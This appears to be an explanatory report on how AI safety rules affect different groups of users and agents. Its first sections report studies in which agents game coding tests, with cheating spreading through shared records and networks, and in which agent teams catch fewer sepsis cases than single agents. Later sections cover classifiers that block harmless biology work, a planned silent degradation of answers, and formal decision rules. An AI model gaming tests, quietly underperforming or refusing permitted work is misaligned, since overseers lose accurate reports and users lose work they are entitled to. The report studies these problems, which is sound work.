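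When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this first-round rate to a sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

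The size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

GPT-4.1 cheated least at first, but its cheating rate rose the most, so an operator could not have predicted the ranking from the starting rates. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

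Cheats influenced other agents even after a reviewer rejected them. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An operator that switches a rule on and off within one team should therefore start each period with new conversations and clean shared files.

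Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. This is spillover, as in the invented case, because changing the behaviour of a quarter of the agents changed what the others did. Each figure comes from 764 agents in only four networks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the rest 2%, but cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned after the first cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

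Timing mattered in smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one recorded as accepted. Violations under an unchanged rule can therefore range from rare to almost universal, depending on what other agents have done. Because every agent in these experiments had the rule against cheating, the results don't measure the rule's own effect.

### Teams that are less safe than a single agent

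Agents can also make each other less careful without any of them setting a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same job. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it couldn't do both. The safety score was the share of cases caught. The study used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and setup.

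Teams usually caught fewer cases than single agents, but the gap varied widely by model. It was 59 points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted a team's score from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's score on another task.

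Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not reliably work, and neither did having agents review each other's code. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable approach, and it held up in the worst tenth of runs as well as on average. On the news task, Opus 4.6 with this combination still scored about 8 points below the single agent.

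The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it. In a regression across models, accounting for these three behaviours reduced a single agent's advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The gain from the written specification barely changed, so the specification probably worked by making the agents more cautious in general. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of setups, because nobody randomised the three behaviours, and the AI model that labelled them knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

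The most relevant result for an operator is that giving every programmer agent the same safety rule failed. It was less effective than giving the job to one agent. Tests on single agents could not have revealed this, so the operator should test a rule in teams built like the ones that will use it.

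## Deciding what to do when the harm is concentrated

Once a test shows that a rule harms one kind of work, the operator has to decide whether to change the rule. Anthropic faced this decision in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model whose skills in biology and cybersecurity it considered too dangerous to release without new safeguards. Classifiers screen each request, and when one fires, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

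When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

### How both statements can be true

Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and 95% of those fall back. Biology then causes fallbacks in

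0.03 × 0.95 = 2.85% of all sessions

The other safeguards could trigger in 2.2% of the remaining sessions without pushing the total above 5%. A biologist would get a fallback in 19 of 20 sessions, while most other people would rarely see one.

A 5% average could also come from fallbacks that occur at random. A user with 20 sessions would then have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of having at least one. If the same number of fallbacks were concentrated on one user in twenty, those users would have one in every session and the rest would have none.

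| Measure, with 20 sessions per user | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 5% | 5% |
| Users with at least one fallback | 64% | 5% |
| Users with a fallback in more than half of their sessions | Almost 0% | 5% |

If an operator reported only how many users had ever encountered a fallback, the concentrated pattern would look better than the even one. The last row is the most useful for finding people who can hardly use the product.

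Rates per request can be even more misleading. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays with Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back. Suppose every session has 40 requests, a classifier flags the 11th in 5% of sessions, and no user switches back. The classifier flags only 0.125% of requests, but Opus answers 30 of the 40 requests in each of those sessions, which is 3.75% of all requests.

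The classifiers also check stored memory, files and search results, so content the user didn't type can trigger them, and the same person could get a fallback repeatedly. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who got a fallback on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where Famulare had typed only "hello!" The bug report doesn't establish the cause or how many others had the same problem, but an average across sessions would not have revealed it.

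### What outside testers found

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected the rates that independent evaluators saw in June:

| Test | Refusals or fallbacks |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks | About 35% of tasks |
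| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A customer with scientific work would have learned almost nothing about the safeguards from the overall index.

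Which of the two scores applies depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's own apps switch to the fallback automatically when a request is flagged. Through the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback, so the same classifier can lower the quality of one customer's answer and leave another customer with no answer.

A smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, asked 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked Fable 5 on none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but on 8 of 15 in college medicine, 9 of 15 in college chemistry, 11 of 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for the headline finding,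 that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, is weaker, because a gap of four questions in 15 has a p-value of about 0.10.

The same test found no blocks on 15 computer security questions, although Vals AI saw refusals nearly every time on that subject. The two sets presumably tested different things, such as textbook knowledge in one and practical work in the other. "Cybersecurity" is therefore too broad a category for deciding whom a safeguard hurts.

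### Changes between June and November

Fable 5 was offline for most of June because the US government had imposed export controls on it after researchers reported a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

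Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. In signal detection theory, widening this margin lowers the whole system's refusal criterion.

The July change may also have hurt performance on some tasks more than others. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway benchmark than in June. Scores fell most on observability tasks, which involve monitoring running software, and were more stable on integration tasks. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether the new classifier caused the drop.

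In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

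An 85% cut in total fallbacks can leave the worst-hit group no better off. Suppose that 100,000 sessions include 2,600 with everyday biology questions and 400 with professional research, and that 95% of each group falls back at first. That makes 2,470 + 380 = 2,850 fallbacks, and an 85% cut leaves about 428. If the classifier still catches research as often as before, 380 of those 428 are research sessions. The fallback rate for everyday questions has dropped from 95% to about 2%, but the rate for research is still 95%, and research now accounts for 89% of fallbacks instead of 13%.

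Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, later applied the 85% figure more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the figure covers only those requests, about 370 everyday fallbacks would remain in the example and the total would fall by 74%. A percentage reduction is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which requests it covers.

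Anthropic also relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1. Users could now ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and for finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs still went to Opus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

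The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards in biology and cybersecurity as strong, and invites organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Mythos is the same model and differs only in having looser safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

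### Six possible responses

An operator can keep the rule, narrow it, make its consequence milder, exempt verified users, vary it by group, or withdraw it. Anthropic has used most of these options on Fable 5, often several at once.

Keeping a broad rule makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and nobody can yet separate safe requests from dangerous ones. In June, Anthropic said its alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. But a temporary rule can become permanent because the people it hurts are too few to affect the averages, so the operator should set a review date when adopting it.

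Narrowing a rule is an improvement only if the classifier gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just blocking fewer requests. Anthropic says it verified that the August classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. It did not report how often the classifier missed such requests before and after the change, so its announcement can't show how much of the 85% came from better accuracy rather than a looser threshold.

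Letting a substitute model answer helps to the extent that it can do the task. On GPQA Diamond, letting Opus answer recovered 38 points. The loss is larger on harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that where the classifiers fire, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If, for illustration, Fable's stricter safeguards intervened on a tenth of the tasks, that gap would mean they lowered success on those tasks by about 51 points.

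A softer consequence should also be visible. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, on requests about developing frontier language models. After protests it apologised and switched to a visible fallback, as Simon Willison recorded on his blog. A customer who doesn't know that a safeguard has intervened will blame the model or the prompt, and neither the customer nor an outside evaluator can count these interventions. Even a visible fallback can cost the customer money. In October Anthropic was charging for requests that its biology classifier blocked before any answer began, partly to deter coordinated attacks.

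Exempting verified users from the rule bases the decision on who is asking rather than on the request. This suits work such as virology, where a legitimate request and a dangerous one can be identical. But some legitimate users may be unable to get the exemption. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access, so the exemption would not have reduced the rule's harm to an independent researcher elsewhere.

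Tailoring by group means setting different rules for different agents or types of work. Anthropic does this by matching each model's safeguards to its capabilities, which is why a request that Fable blocks can go to Opus. Withdrawal is the right response when no version of the rule does enough good to justify its harm, or when the operator can't find out quickly enough what has gone wrong. Anthropic, for example, withdrew the instruction meant to make Claude Code less wordy.

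### One rule for everyone or different rules for different groups

Supporters of uniform rules can argue that they are more predictable. A developer who builds a product on an agent needs to know what it will refuse, and it is hard to plan around a rule that varies with the customer, the model and the task. A uniform rule is also easier to audit. Separate settings for five models and eight types of task would create 40 combinations to check, each with a fraction of the data, so some exemptions would be based on noise.

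People also make false claims to get exemptions. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Suppose 1,000 people apply for access to a biology model and 10 of them are attackers. If the checks reject 90% of the attackers and 5% of the legitimate researchers, about 940 researchers and one attacker get in. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one attacker could do with the model.

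One argument for tailored rules is that a uniform rule affects people differently. Fable 5's classifiers applied to everyone, but they blocked a virologist from using most of the model and didn't affect a philosopher. If one setting has to cover everyone, the most dangerous use largely determines it, so people doing harmless work in the same field are restricted too. An operator that can tailor rules can also still give every group the same one, so in theory the best tailored policy is at least as good as the best uniform one, provided the operator knows the effects perfectly and no one makes false claims.

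Real operators have neither, so the dispute is mostly about how large those errors are. A few published exemptions for groups with large, repeated losses would capture much of the benefit while keeping the policy simple enough to audit, which forty settings based on noisy estimates would not do. The evidence from Fable is consistent with this view but can't confirm it, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of misuse under uniform and tailored safeguards.

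### Formal decision rules

The simplest formal rule adds up weighted costs. Let L be the number of legitimate sessions that fail because of a safety rule, D the number of dangerous answers that still get through, and W the number of failed sessions the operator would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. The operator chooses the option with the lowest

L + W × D

This includes every loss regardless of who suffers it, so one customer losing 40 sessions counts the same as 40 customers losing one session each.

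The operator can address concentrated harm directly by limiting the worst group's loss. For example, it might rule out any option that lowers a group's success rate by more than 10 percentage points, then choose the cheapest of the rest. The result depends heavily on how finely the operator divides the groups. If there are many small groups, the operator should apply the limit to shrunken estimates or retest any group that fails.

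Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, propose a third measure, the average conditional risk. It is the share of the population in groups that do worse on average under a new policy than under the old one. With τ(x) for the conditional effect among cases with features x,

average conditional risk = P(τ(X) < 0)

In their example, half of the population is in group A and half in group B. One policy raises A's outcome by 4 and lowers B's by 2, while another raises both by 1. Both policies have an average gain of 1, but the average conditional risk is 50% for the first and zero for the second. Collecting more data would not reduce the 50%, because the first policy really does affect the two groups differently. A randomised test can estimate the average conditional risk, but not the share of individual cases made worse off.

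Because an operator never knows the true effects, Jia and colleagues calculate the probability that each group loses, given the data and a prior model, and average those probabilities over the population. They then look for the policy with the highest expected benefit among those that keep this average below a chosen limit.

The limit can make decisions very cautious. Suppose a change has an expected benefit of 10 in one group (standard deviation 10) and 1 in another (standard deviation about 0.3). The chance of harm is 16% in the first group and about 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large, applying the change to everyone gives an average risk of 8%. Under a 5% limit, only the second group would get the change, although the expected benefit is ten times as large in the first. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too conservative for someone who only wants the best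 average result.

#### Security ratings in the Vietnam War

Jia and colleagues applied their method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used to rate the security of regions in Vietnam. The system reduced 169 indicators to 20 scores, then used a series of decision tables to combine them into a rating from 1 to 5. Air Force commanders used the ratings to choose targets, with the least secure regions given the highest priority. An earlier study had found that the air strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement.

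The researchers asked whether data available in January 1970 could have improved the tables. They looked for changes that would improve security, economic and civic outcomes while limiting the expected share of regions left worse off. The revised tables rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to economic and political conditions and less to military ones.

Nobody could test the revised ratings. The original system always gave the same rating to regions with the same scores, so the data contained no direct comparison of such regions under different ratings, and the researchers had to extrapolate with a statistical model. An AI operator can avoid this weakness by assigning its rule at random. It can also copy the researchers' decision to keep the original structure of decision tables instead of replacing it with an opaque model, which lets a reader see which regions the new policy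 treats differently.

### A choice on which the rules disagree

This example reuses the hypothetical 100,000 sessions, of which 97,000 are on other subjects, 2,600 are everyday biology questions and 400 are research sessions. Without a safeguard, the agent gives 20 dangerous answers a month. The operator sets W at 100 and considers three safeguards, all of which send flagged requests to a weaker model and don't affect sessions on other subjects.

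| Option | Effect on everyday biology | Effect on research | Sessions lost | Dangerous answers left | Weighted cost | Average conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Broad classifier | −5 points | −40 points | 290 | 2 | 490 | 3% |
| Broad classifier, verified users exempt | −5 points | −8 points | 162 | 5 | 662 | 3% |
| Classifier for research only | 0 | −40 points | 160 | 6 | 760 | 0.4% |

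For the broad classifier, the lost sessions are 0.05 × 2,600 + 0.4 × 400 = 290, and the weighted cost is 290 + 100 × 2 = 490. This is the lowest weighted cost, so an operator using that measure alone would choose the broad classifier. If no group may lose more than 10 points, the broad and research-only classifiers both fail, and the operator would choose the classifier with exemptions. If the average conditional risk may not exceed 1%, the operator would choose the research-only classifier, which has the lowest weighted cost of the options that meet this limit.

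A limit on the average conditional risk permits a 40-point loss for researchers because they are only 0.4% of sessions. It rules out the exemptions because 2,600 everyday sessions are in a group that loses 5 points, and the measure doesn't reflect the size of a group's loss. Jia and colleagues allow for a threshold, so that only groups losing more than a set amount count towards the risk. With a threshold of 10 points, the risk is 0.4% for both classifiers without exemptions and zero for the one with them. A limit of 0.1% would then lead to the same choice as the limit on the worst group. Without such a threshold, the average conditional risk is a poor safeguard against harm concentrated in a small group.

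The choice based on weighted totals depends on W, the number of lost sessions considered as bad as one dangerous answer. The total is 290 + 2W for the broad classifier and 162 + 5W for the version with exemptions, so the version with exemptions has the lower total when W is below about 43. An operator unsure whether W is 30 or 300 can't use these totals to choose between them.

The baseline can matter as much as the rule. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus for everyone, not an unrestricted model. Measured against Opus, researchers who fall back to it lose little, and even the broad classifier could pass both limits. This baseline was reasonable for the launch, but it became less useful once Anthropic had a narrower classifier ready, because the alternative to the old safeguards was then Fable 5 with the narrower classifier.

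### People who appear in no user metric

The column of dangerous answers is the hardest to fill in. Most of the people a biology safeguard protects are not customers, so harm to them won't show up in ratings or cancelled subscriptions. A live test can't show that the harm is rare enough either. Even if 100,000 sessions contain no catastrophic misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would be intolerable for a widely used model. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of what the model can help an attacker do. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor develop a biological weapon.

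An operator that can't estimate this benefit can still calculate how large it would have to be to justify the safeguard. In the example, the broad classifier causes 290 lost sessions and prevents 18 dangerous answers, so it is better than no safeguard if preventing one such answer is worth more than about 16 lost sessions. Almost anyone would accept that tradeoff to prevent advice that could help start an epidemic, but many operators would not accept it to prevent a minor policy violation.

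Some of the losses fall on outsiders too. A researcher who can't use the best model may take longer to develop a treatment, and the operator's data doesn't include the patients waiting for it, just as it doesn't include the people a weapon might have killed. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. Counting 400 research sessions as 0.4% of the traffic therefore probably understates the harm of blocking them, and the operator should weight that work separately rather than by session count.
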